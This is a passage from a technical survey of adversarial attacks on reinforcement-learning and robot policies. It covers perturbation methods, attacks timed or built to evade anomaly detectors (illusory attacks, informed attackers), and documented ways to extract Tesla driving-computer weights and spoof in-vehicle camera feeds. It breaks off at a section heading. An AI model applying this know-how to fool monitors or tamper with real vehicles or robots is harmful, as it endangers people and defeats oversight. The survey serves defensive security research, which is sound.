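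Fan and colleagues attacked two simulated car tasks, two drone tasks and one driving map, using three budgets for each. The largest budget was 0.2 in three of the car and drone tasks, 0.05 in the fourth and 0.007 on the driving map. These budgets apply to raw sensor values, so they aren't comparable with pixel budgets. In one car task, the policy left its corridor or broke its speed limit on an average of 0.1 steps per episode without an attack, and on 257 of 300 steps at the largest budget. In one drone task, the number of steps with a violation rose from 0 to 256. On the driving map, the policy went from almost never speeding to speeding on about 12 steps per episode, while its return fell only from 256.5 to 246.7.

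The attack did more harm than random perturbations in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and budget. In 7 of those 12, it also beat two attacks that used the target's own estimates of future reward and cost. Random perturbations did more harm in the remaining three combinations, all at small or medium budgets, so the attacker's models are not always reliable. Across 11 pairs of policies trained separately for the same task, recordings of one policy worked about as well for attacking the other as recordings of the target itself.

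The same researchers also ran the attack on a real wheeled robot on an indoor track. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs under attack, in none of 20 runs without an attack, and in none of 5 runs with random perturbations of the same size. To see how much the weights helped, they then gave the attacker the policy's true gradients. The share of each run that the robot lost to safety violations or to leaving the track rose from 65% to 82%, but with so few runs the difference could be due to chance. The weights mattered more for a cruder attack, which tries only to change the action as much as possible. Under that attack, the robot lost 84% of each run with the true gradients and 35% with the substitute's. A good model of what counts as unsafe therefore made up for much of the attacker's missing knowledge of the weights.

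The policy received 130 numbers, 128 of which came from another network that had compressed the robot's camera image. The attacker altered those numbers directly, which Fan and colleagues describe as a compromised perception pipeline. They did not try to fool the camera.

### Queries against large robot models

An attacker who can query a policy can estimate its gradient without a substitute model by raising and then lowering each pixel's value and comparing the outputs. An image of 84 × 84 pixels requires 2 × 84 × 84 = 14,112 queries. Xiao and colleagues reduced this to between about 1,200 and 6,100 by sampling pixels and then searching near those with large gradients. They still list the method as too slow to run on every frame in real time.

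*BadWAM* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2026) attacks world-action models, large robot models that learn to predict how a scene will change along with the actions to take. These models plan a sequence of actions, carry out part of it, then replan from a new image. The attacker needs only 17 queries at each replan. The attacker randomly raises or lowers every pixel value, queries the model with that pattern and with its opposite, and keeps whichever changes the planned actions more. The attacker does this eight times, and uses the remaining query on the unaltered image for comparison.

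The attack could change a pixel's brightness by at most 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image. On LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks for a robot arm, it cut one model's success rate from 96.5% to 43.1%. Success rates fell less for two other models, for which Li and colleagues also report results with random noise and with an attacker who has the weights.

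| Success rate on LIBERO | No attack | Random noise | 17 queries | Weights known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that predicts future images and actions together | 98.1% | 71.0% | 61.5% | 49.2% |
| Model that predicts the future first, then the actions | 98.4% | 75.2% | 66.1% | 52.8% |

Random noise appears to account for most of the damage done by Li and colleagues' attack, though they call noise much weaker than the attack. In the first model, the attack lowered success by 37 points, and noise of the same size lowered it by 27, nearly three quarters as much. The proportion is similar in the second model. This is less surprising given how little the attacker can learn from the queries. It tries eight random directions in an image of about 300,000 numbers, which is closer to choosing among noise patterns than to following a gradient.

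The robot models also tolerated small changes better than the Atari policies did. A variant of the attack, designed to also keep the model's predicted future unchanged, left success at about 97% with a budget of 0.01 and reduced it to zero with a budget of 0.20. On RoboTwin, a second set of simulated tasks, the main attack lowered the three models' success rates by only 7 to 18 points.

*BadWAM* assumes an attacker who can intercept the camera image inside the system, query the model and replace the image before the model receives it. Li and colleagues say they do not claim that the perturbations would work as physical patterns. They did not run the attack on real robots, because it is designed to find actions that fail and they could not predict what those actions would do.

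### Patterns computed in advance

Tekgul and Marchal let the attacker read the weights but limited the time to use them. In Pong, their DQN agent leaves 16.3 milliseconds free in each frame. FGSM takes 1.3 milliseconds, but the method that averages gradients over a run of frames during play takes 5.3 seconds. Because the agent makes one decision every four frames, an attacker using the slower method must either freeze the game or let about 81 decisions pass before the attack begins (5.3 seconds divided by 4 × 16.3 milliseconds).

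FGSM is fast enough, but the attacker must also overwrite frames already stored in the agent's memory. Making FGSM faster would not remove that need, because its change to the first of the four frames depends on the fourth.

A universal perturbation, one fixed pattern added to every observation, solves both problems. The attacker copies the policy's weights, watches one episode and saves the moments at which the choice of action matters more than average. The algorithm goes through these moments one by one. Whenever the current pattern doesn't change the agent's action, the algorithm finds the smallest addition that would, adds it to the pattern and trims the result to fit the budget. It stops when the pattern changes the action in 95% of the saved moments.

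Computing the pattern for the Pong agent took about 36 seconds when each of the four frames could have its own pattern, and 138 seconds when all four had to share one. Adding the pattern takes 0.027 milliseconds. The attacker adds the pattern to each frame as the frame arrives, and the agent itself stores the altered frame. Since the pattern doesn't depend on the observation, the attacker no longer needs to read the observations during the attack.

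At ε = 0.01, the attacker did almost as much damage without the time to compute. FGSM took the Pong agent's score from +21 to −21, while four patterns took it to −21 and one pattern to −19.8. In Freeway, FGSM cut a DQN agent's score from 34 to 0, and the two universal attacks cut it to 2.1 and 4.0. FGSM was the most effective attack at smaller budgets, but the four-pattern version still cut the return by more than half in every Atari experiment once ε reached 0.004.

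Tekgul and Marchal found similar results for two simulated walking robots, whose observations are joint positions and speeds instead of pixels. The attacker has 7.9 milliseconds per step, which is more than enough for both FGSM and the universal pattern. These attacks needed ε of about 0.2 to work well. One reason is that they lowered the agent's estimate of its future reward, which doesn't always change its action.

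### Search against a slow model

Against large robot models, it is much harder to finish a new search in time at each step. Li and colleagues found that, for the first model in the table, the search took 2.6 seconds per replan with one query and 28.7 seconds with 32. The time grows almost in proportion to the number of queries, so their standard attack should take about 15 seconds. They warn that the software was a prototype and collected a lot of statistics while running.

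The model plans 32 actions at a time. Even if the robot carried out all 32 before taking a new observation, it would have to act only about twice a second to give the attacker 15 seconds. At 20 actions a second, it would finish the plan in 1.6 seconds, less time than the prototype needed with a single query. A simulation can be paused while the attacker computes, but a real robot would stand still between plans, and its operator would probably notice.

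Better software would narrow the gap but not close it, because the model has to run 18 times per plan instead of once, with 17 of those runs for the attacker. The two queries in each pair can run in parallel, but each of the eight rounds depends on the one before. An attacker could avoid adding work to the robot's own computer by searching for perturbations on a related model. Perturbations found on one of the three models and applied to another did nearly as much harm as a direct attack, leaving the robot's success rates only 2 to 5 points higher. That attacker would still have to search every time the robot replans, but could use faster hardware if they had it.

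Knowing the weights removes most of the time pressure on the attacker. The attacker in the last column of the table computed one perturbation at the start of each episode, in 16 gradient steps, and did more damage than the one who searched again at every replan. Time is also less of a problem when the policy is small, even without the weights. Fan and colleagues ran their 25-step search on a workstation while the real robot was driving, using networks with only two small hidden layers. For now, the shortage of time mainly protects large models from attackers who can only query them.

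### Fewer steps, better chosen

An episode of L steps gives the attacker 2^L ways to choose which steps to alter, far too many to try. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used a simple rule instead. For each observation they computed

c(o_t) = max_a π(a | o_t) − min_a π(a | o_t),

the gap between the probabilities of the agent's most and least preferred actions, and attacked only when the gap exceeded a threshold. While the ball in Pong is far away, the agent has little preference between moving up and down, and a wrong move does no harm. When the ball is about to reach the paddle, one action is much better than the others and the gap is large. At those moments the attacker pushed the agent towards its least preferred action.

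In five Atari games, an attack that altered only about a quarter of the steps did as much damage as one that altered every step. This agrees with the result of Kos and Song, whose attacker used the agent's estimate of future reward to choose which frames to alter.

Attacking less often makes an attack harder to notice, but it takes away less power than it seems to. To recognise the right moment, the attacker still has to read every observation and compute the policy's response, and it must be able to alter any of them. Lin and colleagues also computed each perturbation with an optimisation method that Xiao and colleagues list as too slow for real time. An attacker without the weights times the attack less well. In *Snooping Attacks*, the attacker predicted the next frame for each possible action and estimated how much reward would follow. Attacks timed this way did clearly better than attacks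 at random moments, but worse than those timed by a substitute trained in the game.

Lin and colleagues also tried to steer the agent to a state of the attacker's choosing. Their program predicted the outcomes of 2,000 possible action sequences, picked the most promising one, and altered the observation so that the agent would take the first action in that sequence. It then planned again from the new state. The agent ended up in the chosen state more than 70% of the time. This attack needs a model of how the game responds to actions, and much more computation than an attack that only lowers the score.

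### Perturbations that change slowly

The full-access attacker may push a sensor reading up by ε at one step and down by ε at the next. Few natural disturbances behave like this. Wind that blows from one side usually keeps doing so for a while. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, added a second limit,

‖δ_{t+1} − δ_t‖ ≤ ε̄,

which restricts how much the perturbation may change between steps. They generally set ε̄ to a fifth of ε, so under the maximum norm an attacker needs at least ten steps to move a reading from one extreme to the other. If ε̄ is 2ε or more, the limit has no effect.

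Liang and colleagues tested this attacker on five simulated walking and running robots and found that it could still do serious damage. Robots trained with WocaR-RL, an earlier defence, kept their balance under ordinary attacks but tended to fall to one side under attacks that changed slowly. Liang and colleagues conclude that limiting how quickly an attack can change can make the attacker stronger, because a steady push in one direction may be harder to withstand than alternating pushes, and because a smaller set of options makes a good attack easier to find.

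An attacker limited to slow changes can't be stronger than the ordinary attacker, who may also change the perturbation slowly. If the slow attack does more damage in an experiment, the search for the ordinary attack missed a stronger one. This is the hardness inversion that Gilmer and colleagues recommend checking for. The defence had resisted the attacks that earlier searches found, but those searches had missed others, including a steady push.

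### Which power the damage depends on

Whether an attacker could replace a missing power with something else is a better guide to that power's importance than the damage reported in different studies. Damage is a poor guide because it also depends on how well the experimenters tuned the attack. *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) automated the choice of attack method, budget and settings against DreamerV3, a world-model agent. On Atari games, this search roughly doubled the average loss of reward compared with a baseline, from 0.497 to 1.034 on a normalised scale, even though the attacker had write access in both cases.

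By that measure, the damage depends most on write access, the ability to change what the policy receives. Attackers replaced the weights with a substitute policy, queries with recordings, and computation during the attack with computation beforehand. No experiment replaced write access or removed it completely, so its importance is partly an inference. Kos and Song came closest to removing it. Their attacker had the weights but altered only every tenth frame, and did little harm. By contrast, adding random noise to every image, which requires no knowledge of the policy, reduced the large robot models' successes by a quarter.

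Some knowledge of the policy is the attacker's second most important power. Random noise hardly affected the Pong agents at budgets where computed perturbations made them lose every point, and it never drove the real robot off its track. But the knowledge can be approximate, and an attacker can often get it by watching the policy act. An operator who keeps the weights secret but leaves the sensor data open to changes therefore takes away only the power that attackers need less.

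| Study | Power removed | Power kept, besides write access | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | weights | the game to train in | large in most Atari games, but less than with the weights |
| *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* | weights and the game | reading frames, overhearing actions | about the same as with a substitute trained in the game |
| Fan and colleagues | weights and queries | reading observations, 20 recordings, a copy of the task | unsafe steps in one car task rise from 0.1 to 257 out of 300 |
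| Li and colleagues | weights | reading images, 17 queries per replan | success of one robot model falls from 96.5% to 43.1% |
| Tekgul and Marchal | computing and reading during the attack | weights, one episode watched beforehand | Pong score falls from +21 to about −20 or −21 |
| Kos and Song | writing to most frames | weights, reading every frame | little at every tenth frame, large at well-chosen frames |
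| Lin and colleagues | writing to about three steps in four | weights, reading every frame | the same as when attacking every step |
| Liang and colleagues | sudden changes | reading and altering every step, practice against the victim | robots that resist ordinary attacks tend to fall |

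## Whether small changes to observations go unnoticed

Papers that limit the attacker to small perturbations usually give stealth as the reason. The limit comes from research on image classifiers, which used a small distance between two images as a proxy for a change that nobody can see. But a classifier processes each image separately, whereas an agent receives a sequence of observations, and its actions partly determine what it should observe next.

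### Observations that don't follow from the actions

In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) object that standard attacks ignore the connection between successive observations. Suppose an agent balances a pole on a cart. If the attacker chooses each perturbation separately, to do the most harm at that step, the cart may appear slightly too far left at one step and slightly too far right at the next. Each observation looks normal, but the cart seems to jump in a way that no push could have caused. Anyone with a model of how the cart responds to pushes can notice this.

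A linear system shows what such a model can detect. Let the true state follow s_{t+1} = A s_t + B a_t, where the matrices A and B describe how the state develops and how actions affect it. The agent sees s_t + δ_t. A detector that knows A and B predicts the next observation from the current one and the action, and the prediction misses by

δ_{t+1} − A δ_t.

A perturbation adds no prediction error only if it changes over time as the system itself would. With an exact model and no noise, the defender can detect any other perturbation, however small. Real models are inexact and real sensors are noisy, so a perturbation can go unnoticed if the error it adds is well below the errors already present. How small it must be therefore depends on how well the defender can predict the next observation.

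The formula also suggests that a constant perturbation is harder to detect than one that changes at every step. If the system changes slowly, A is close to the identity matrix, and a constant δ nearly cancels out.

### A limit on divergence

Franzmeyer and colleagues replace the limit on size with a limit on how much the attack changes the statistics of what the agent experiences. Let τ be a trajectory, the sequence of observations the agent receives and actions it takes. Let P(τ) be its probability without an attack and P_ν(τ) its probability under attack ν. The attacker must satisfy

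KL(P ‖ P_ν) = E_{τ∼P} [log (P(τ) / P_ν(τ))] ≤ κ.

The left-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. (Franzmeyer and colleagues write ε for the limit; κ avoids confusion with the perturbation budget.)

The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. A detector decides from the trajectory whether to raise an alarm, so if the distributions are identical, it raises one equally often with and without an attack. A detector that gives a false alarm in 3% of normal episodes also detects 3% of attacked ones. Any increase in the detection rate raises the false alarm rate by the same amount, so the detector is no better than guessing, and collecting more episodes doesn't help.

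If κ is above zero, Pinsker's inequality implies that any detector's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most √(κ/2). With κ = 0.01 per episode, this limit is about 7 percentage points, so a detector with a 3% false-alarm rate catches at most about 10% of attacked episodes. However, divergences add up over independent episodes. After 100 episodes the total is 1 and the limit rises to about 71 points. An attacker who wants to stay undetected for months therefore needs a much smaller κ than one who needs only a single episode.

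### A one-step example

Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate the idea with an episode that consists of one decision. The system starts in one of two states, which we can call A and B, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. The agent sees the state and picks the action that suits it. It earns an average of 1 without an attack, 0 under an unrestricted attack and 1/6 under the best undetectable one. Various payoffs would give these averages. As an illustration, let the right action earn 2 in state A and 1/2 in state B, and the wrong action nothing. Without an attack, the agent earns

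1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1.

The unrestricted attacker always shows the wrong state, so the agent always picks the wrong action and earns 0. But the agent also sees A two-thirds of the time instead of one-third. In 100 episodes, A would appear about 67 times instead of the expected 33 or so, a difference of seven standard deviations.

The undetectable attacker has to keep the frequency of A at 1/3. When the true state is A, this attacker always shows B. When the true state is B, the attacker shows A half the time and B the other half. The agent then sees A with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, and B with probability 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, exactly as it would without an attack. It picks the right action only when the state is B and the attacker shows B, so it earns

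1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

The attacker shows a false state in two out of three episodes, and each change is as large as the example allows. The attack is undetectable only because the agent doesn't see its rewards. Franzmeyer and colleagues make this assumption, which is common for agents that have finished training. With the payoffs above, an agent that saw its rewards would know something was wrong at the first reward of zero.

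### Detection rates in simulation

For longer tasks, Franzmeyer and colleagues build an undetectable attack by simulation. In a pole-balancing task, the attacker mirrors the first observation, so a pole leaning slightly left appears to lean slightly right. The mirrored observation is just as likely in a normal episode because the starting positions are symmetric. From then on, the attacker ignores the true state and shows the agent a simulation that responds to its actions, so the agent balances a simulated pole while the real one falls over. Franzmeyer and colleagues call this a perfect illusory attack and prove that some environments don't allow it. For example, if a system always starts in the same state and has no randomness, the only believable observations are the true ones.

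They also trained attackers that trade some stealth for more damage. These attackers were penalized whenever an observation departed from what the previous observation and the agent's action would lead to. The victims were four simulated physical systems, each monitored by a detector that had learned how the system normally behaves. The detector adds up signs of abnormal behavior over time, and the researchers tuned it to give a false alarm in about 3% of normal episodes. The standard attack in the table is a network trained to lower the victim's return within a budget. The budgets apply to observations scaled by their largest value. Each entry gives the victim's return, followed by the share of episodes that the detector flagged.

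| System | No attack | Standard, budget 0.05 | Standard, budget 0.2 | Trained illusory, budget 0.2 | Perfect illusory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 500 (3%) | 9 (81%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (4%) | 30 (3%) |
| Pendulum | −189 (3%) | −797 (76%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (4%) | −1,205 (3%) |
| Two-legged runner | 2,595 (3%) | −1,571 (100%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (3%) |
| One-legged hopper | 958 (3%) | 144 (87%) | −762 (96%) | −261 (2%) | 679 (3%) |

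Cutting the standard attack's budget to a quarter made it somewhat harder to detect, but the detector still flagged at least three-quarters of the episodes. Another standard attack on the cart, with a budget of 0.05, lowered the return only from 500 to 485, yet the detector flagged it 87% of the time. These budgets are far larger than the 0.001 used against Atari policies, so the results don't show how well the detector would catch perturbations that small. The researchers also tuned the trained illusory attack to this detector's sensitivity, and a different detector might catch it more often. The perfect attack doesn't depend on the detector, but it lowered the hopper's return much less.

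People also noticed the standard attacks. Ten graduate students watched videos of the normal cart and pendulum, then judged whether short clips showed the same system. They marked 34% of the unattacked clips as different, 81% and 83% of those under the two standard attacks, and 32% of those under the trained illusory attack. The group was small and marked a third of the normal clips as different, so the study can't rule out a modest ability to spot illusory attacks. The clips showed objects in the wrong place, not faint noise in a camera image, so the results are weak evidence of whether people would notice FGSM on a screen.

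### Predicting frames and watching actions

In *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017) proposed a detector for agents that see images. A network predicts the current frame from earlier frames and actions, and the policy processes both the real frame and the predicted one. If the two lead to very different action probabilities, the detector reports an attack and the agent acts on the predicted frame. The earlier frames may contain perturbations too, but the attacker designed those to fool the policy, so they should have little effect on the network that predicts frames. In five Atari games, with ε = 0.003 and half of the steps under attack, the method compared well with detectors that examine one frame at a time.

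Tekgul and Marchal rebuilt this defence and tested it against universal perturbations, the fixed patterns that an attacker computes in advance. In Pong at ε = 0.01, it restored the agent's perfect score of +21 under FGSM, but raised the score only to about 0 under the two patterns described earlier. It didn't help against a third pattern, computed by averaging gradients over recorded frames, and the agent lost every point. This may be because a fixed pattern is also present in the earlier frames, so the predicting network copies it into its prediction. When the budget was doubled, the defence worked better against the first two patterns, and the agent scored about 5 and 9, so the smaller budget helped the attacker here.

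Tekgul and Marchal's own detector uses only the agent's actions, not its observations. It records how often each action follows each other action during 12 normal games, then uses 24 more normal games to set a threshold for how far these frequencies usually differ from the recorded ones. In Pong, it detected all five attacks against all three kinds of agent, with no false alarms. In Freeway, it did the same for 12 of the 15 combinations of agent and attack, but in the worst of the other three it missed half of the attacked games. It was also less reliable in Breakout, where an attacked agent often lost before the detector had enough actions to analyse.

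Slow detection would be a bigger problem outside games, because a car can crash within seconds. In most of the tests, the detector ignored the first 400 steps of each game. If a step is one decision, made every four frames at 60 frames a second, the detector can't raise an alarm for about the first 27 seconds.

Tekgul and Marchal suggest that the agent stop playing when the detector raises an alarm, which prevented every loss in their Pong tests. A robot could also stop when the alarm is raised, but an attacker who only wants to stop the robot could set off the alarm on purpose.

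Newer detectors also check whether several sensors agree. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, built one for simulated cars that compares three cameras with overlapping views over two successive frames. They trained it on three attacks: blur caused by sound waves, coloured strips caused by electromagnetic interference, and ghost objects added as bounded perturbations. It then classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, taking 0.16 milliseconds for each, but the test used the same three attacks. Two general anomaly detectors that hadn't been trained on the attacks recognised every instance of the blur but none of the ghost objects. The perfect score therefore shows that a small network can recognise attacks it was trained on, but gives little reason to expect it to recognise new ones.

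### Attackers who know the detector

The attackers in these three studies didn't know about the detector. Tekgul and Marchal acknowledge that an attacker who knew about their detector could escape it by altering fewer observations, though they expect this to weaken the attack. It might not weaken it much, since attacks on a well-chosen quarter of the steps did full damage to other Atari agents. An illusory attack with zero divergence would escape completely, because it also leaves the frequencies of the actions unchanged. Sahu and colleagues leave attackers who know about the detector to later research, and argue that these attackers would need sound or radio signals too precise to produce easily.

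In *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) tested an attacker who knows the defence. The defence uses one network that learns to reproduce normal sequences of observations, and flags an observation when the network reproduces it badly. A second network then replaces the flagged observation with an estimate of the true one. The informed attacker has access to both networks and searches for perturbations that mislead the policy through the second while the first still reproduces them well. Across five simulated robots, with two policies for each and four attacks, knowing the defence lowered the return by at most 28% compared with the same attack by an uninformed attacker.

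That figure is probably too low. In 23 of the 40 combinations, the agent earned more against the informed attacker than against the uninformed one. This is another case of hardness inversion, in which the search missed a stronger attack. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the randomness in their networks and the difficulty of fooling the policy and the detector at the same time. Both may be real obstacles, but a better search could overcome them.

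In theory, the contest depends on who has the better model of the system. Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, consider an attacker who first watches the system to learn how it behaves, then takes control of it and shows the agent a simulation. There is no perturbation budget. The agent has learned an estimate Q̂(s, a) of its future return from each state and action. At each step it computes

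d = Q̂(s, a) − r − γ V̂(s′),

where r is the reward, γ the discount factor, s′ the next state it is shown and V̂(s′) its estimate of the return from there. If its estimates are right and nobody interferes, d averages zero for each pair of state and action. A flawed simulation shifts the average.

Suppose the agent's estimates are off by at most e, and let Φ be the smallest shift that the attacker's mistakes cause for any pair of state and action. Without an attack, the average of d stays within (1 + γ)e of zero. With one, it is at least Φ − (1 + γ)e away. The two ranges don't overlap if

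Φ > 2(1 + γ)e.

Given enough data, the detector catches the attack without false alarms if the attacker's smallest shift is large enough relative to the agent's largest error. At γ = 0.99, the shift must be about four times the error, which is a demanding condition. If the attacker models even one pair of state and action correctly, Φ is zero and the guarantee no longer holds, although the detector may still notice mistakes elsewhere. Rani and Franceschetti also prove that the time the agent needs to learn the system grows in proportion to the time the attacker has spent learning it, so an attacker who listens longer before acting is harder to catch.

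### Stuxnet and replayed readings

Stuxnet, the replay attack mentioned earlier, is the best-known real case of falsified sensor data. While it attacked Iran's uranium enrichment facility, the operators saw recordings of normal readings rather than slightly altered live ones. Franzmeyer and colleagues cite it, along with incidents in which intruders fed recorded pictures to surveillance cameras, as a reason to study attacks without a perturbation budget.

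Stuxnet shows that a capable attacker may care about stealth and be able to alter sensor data. It is weaker evidence for the full-access attacker, because its false readings misled human operators rather than a neural network, and the damage came from altered commands. The false readings also didn't have to be close to the true ones.

Replaying recorded observations works best when the system is running steadily and nobody expects the readings to change. A recording doesn't respond to new actions. If a car's agent turns the wheel and the camera image keeps showing a straight road, even a crude model of driving will expose the attack. Defenders can create such a test by adding a small secret signal, called a watermark, to the commands and checking whether the readings respond to it. An illusory attack passes ordinary checks of this kind because its simulation responds to the agent's actions.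 But the systems that Franzmeyer and colleagues attacked have at most 17 numbers per observation. To do the same to a car's camera, an attacker would have to generate convincing video that reacts to the steering in real time.

### A realistic stealth constraint

A realistic constraint would limit the attacker's risk of setting off an alarm during the time the attack needs to succeed. If that takes T steps, the attacker must satisfy

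Pr(alarm within T steps, with attack) ≤ Pr(alarm within T steps, without attack) + η,

where η is the extra risk the attacker accepts. The alarm may depend on everything the operator monitors, including data that the attacker can't change. Franzmeyer and colleagues call such protected data "reality feedback" and suggest it may be decisive for safety. A wheel-speed sensor on a separate, secure line can contradict a false picture, however smoothly the picture changes. If the attacker doesn't know which detector the operator uses, a limit on the divergence of all this data together can take the place of the alarm.

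The attack's duration, T, matters as much as η. An attacker who wants to cause one crash may need only a second, which is too little time for many detectors to react, and may not care about an alarm afterwards. But to degrade a factory's output for a year, an attacker has to evade every monitor for the whole year.

Operators also differ in what they monitor. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies attacks meant to increase safety violations under a limit on the perturbation, and measures their stealth partly by how much of the agents' reward they preserve. Preserving the reward would hide an attack from an operator who follows only the overall score, but not from one who also counts violations.

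The need for stealth isn't by itself a reason to prefer attacking observations either. In *Optimal Actuator Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a trained attacker pushed a simulated vehicle off course by altering its actuators from time to time, and a detector that compares predictions with measurements missed many of the attacks.

Keeping the change to each observation small is a reasonable substitute for requiring that the attack go unnoticed when the only monitor is a person glancing at the images or a program that checks them one at a time. If the operator also checks whether each observation follows from the last, the attacker needs a good model of the system and must see the agent's actions to avoid detection. Knowing the policy's weights helps the attacker find a more damaging attack, but the perfect illusory attack doesn't use them.

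## Demonstrated access to policy weights and sensor data

The full-access attacker has to read a policy's weights and alter its observations. Reading the weights is easier, because the attacker needs to do it only once and can use any copy of the machine. Someone who buys a car and extracts its network has the weights of every car that runs the same software. But the attacker has to alter the observations on the victim's own machine while it is running. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) lists the two as separate threats, model extraction and man-in-the-middle attacks.

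Most of the evidence comes from the car studies below, none of which attacked a network trained by reinforcement learning. The networks learned from examples to find lanes, vehicles or a point to steer towards, and conventional control software turned their outputs into commands. The studies therefore show what access an attacker can get, but not how a policy trained by reinforcement learning would respond.

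### Published weights

For some products, the attacker can download the weights. Openpilot, from Comma.ai, is driver-assistance software that owners add to an ordinary car. It controls speed and steering while the driver supervises. According to *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), it supports more than 250 car models and has over 10,000 active users. Because the software is open source, the researchers could copy its driving network and run the copy next to the original in a moving car. An attacker who knows which version a car runs can download its exact weights.

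Developers have also published weights for vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a verbal instruction into robot actions. OpenVLA, a model with seven billion parameters from Stanford University and other institutions, has been public since 2024, and the company Physical Intelligence released the weights of its π0 model in 2025. Users usually fine-tune such a model, training it further on recordings from their own robot. This changes the weights, so an attacker who has only the public model must use it as a substitute for the one running on the robot.

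Perturbations computed on substitute policies often worked against the Atari policies, even though the two had started from different random weights. A fine-tuned model starts from the public weights, so perturbations computed on the public model will probably at least partly carry over. How well they carry over will depend on how much fine-tuning changed the model, so it has to be measured for each product.

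### Weights in locked computers

Tesla doesn't publish the networks behind Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, so outsiders have to break into the car's driving computer to get them. Researchers have done that several times, but they did not always get usable weights even when they controlled the computer.

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes an attack on a Model S, a production car. The researchers had found a way to gain root access (full administrative control) to the Autopilot computer over a mobile or Wi-Fi connection. This let them replace the image observations sent to a neural network and read its output, but it didn't give them gradients. Tesla had converted the network to 8-bit arithmetic and compiled parts of it into a proprietary form, so the researchers treated it as a black box.

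They searched by trial and error instead, and each trial took at least a second because they had to send a picture to the car and wait for the result. They found a barely visible change to one picture that raised the automatic wiper network's rain score from 0.01 to 0.82, and the wipers started on a dry windscreen. The lane-detection network was harder to fool. Slight changes around a lane line hardly affected its output, and only heavy changes made it miss the line.

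Tesla closed the security holes that gave the researchers root access. More recent break-ins require physical possession of the computer, which a car owner who only wants to read its contents already has. *Back in the Driver's Seat*, a 2023 talk at the congress of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, reported root access through voltage glitching, which disturbs a chip's power supply to cause an error. The speakers extracted program code, user data and a key that identifies the individual computer to Tesla's servers.

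Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, in *Glitching AP4*, did the same with Tesla's fourth-generation computer, introduced in 2023. On the single chip they measured, one attempt in 206 succeeded, which at 33 attempts a second means a success about every six seconds. Tesla protects the weights separately. The car downloads them encrypted and decrypts them only inside the secure memory of its neural-network processor. But the researchers list the weights' encryption key among the things an attacker can extract, and someone with that key and the encrypted file should be able to recover the weights. The slides don't present a decrypted network, but they list the weights as the intellectual property most at risk and the search for adversarial attacks as one possible use of the access. Two deeper keys in the chip appeared to be safe.

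The 2025 CCC talk *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain* revealed a flaw in the permanent start-up code of the Tegra X2, an Nvidia chip that Tesla used in two earlier generations of its driving computer. Anyone who can plug into the chip's USB connection can run their own code at the highest level of privilege, and a software update can't fix the flaw because it is part of the chip. Tencent Keen Security Lab had studied one of these generations. An intruder would still have to turn the compiled network into a form that lets them compute gradients.

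A skilled team that owns the product may therefore be able to get its weights even if the maker tries to keep them secret. This strengthens the case for designing the product as if the weights had leaked.

### Altering pictures on their way to the computer

A car's camera sends its pictures to the driving computer over a cable or an internal network, and an attacker who controls that link may be able to change them. The security company Argus hijacked the traffic of a stand-alone automotive camera that neither encrypted nor signed its pictures. The hijack required a physical tap on the link. Jha, Cui and colleagues (2020) based their attack in *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* on this demonstration but did not repeat it. They say they deliberately avoid the question of how an attacker gets in, and they tested the consequences in a simulator running Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software.

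The malware waits until an error about a nearby vehicle or pedestrian would be dangerous, then changes the camera images so that this road user seems to move aside or vanish. Each shift in apparent position stays within the errors that the car's object detector normally makes, so the software that smooths those errors doesn't correct it. An attack typically lasted between 10 and 65 consecutive frames, or 0.7 to 4.3 seconds at the camera's 15 frames a second. The car crashed in 299 of the 568 runs that aimed for a collision. The crash rate was 83% when the target was a pedestrian and 22% when it was a vehicle. The car never crashed in 131 runs with random targets and random timing. Crashes include near misses, because the simulator stopped whenever objects came closer than four metres.

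Peri and Wool (2024), in *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network*, worked with a real camera and network in a Kia test car. Their attacker has already taken over another component on the car's internal network and wants to stop the car gently, for example to rob it. The attack tool inserted ready-made pictures of stop signs and red lights into the video, as whole frames or small patches. A general-purpose object detector, which stood in for the car's own software, recognised the signs. The experiment shows that fake pictures can reach the computer, but no car braked because of them.

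This attack needed no weights or gradients. Peri and Wool also assume that an attacker can't capture the current frame, change it and send it on in time. Their attacker can copy part of the previous frame, add a sign and insert the result into the current one. FGSM needs the current frame, so on this network it would be too slow even if the computation took no time. An attacker could still perturb the previous frame and send it late, but the car would then receive a slightly outdated scene.

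The car's makers could also make the insertion much harder without encrypting anything. Peri and Wool had the receiving side request a slightly different, randomly chosen picture width from the camera for each frame. Inserted patches with the wrong width came out slanted and in the wrong colours, and the detector no longer recognised the sign. The best attack against this defence had a 0.2% chance of showing a recognisable stop sign for 0.2 seconds, whereas stopping a car takes about 2.5 seconds. Peri and Wool assumed that the attacker can't read the requests sent to the camera.

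### Small perturbations in a moving car

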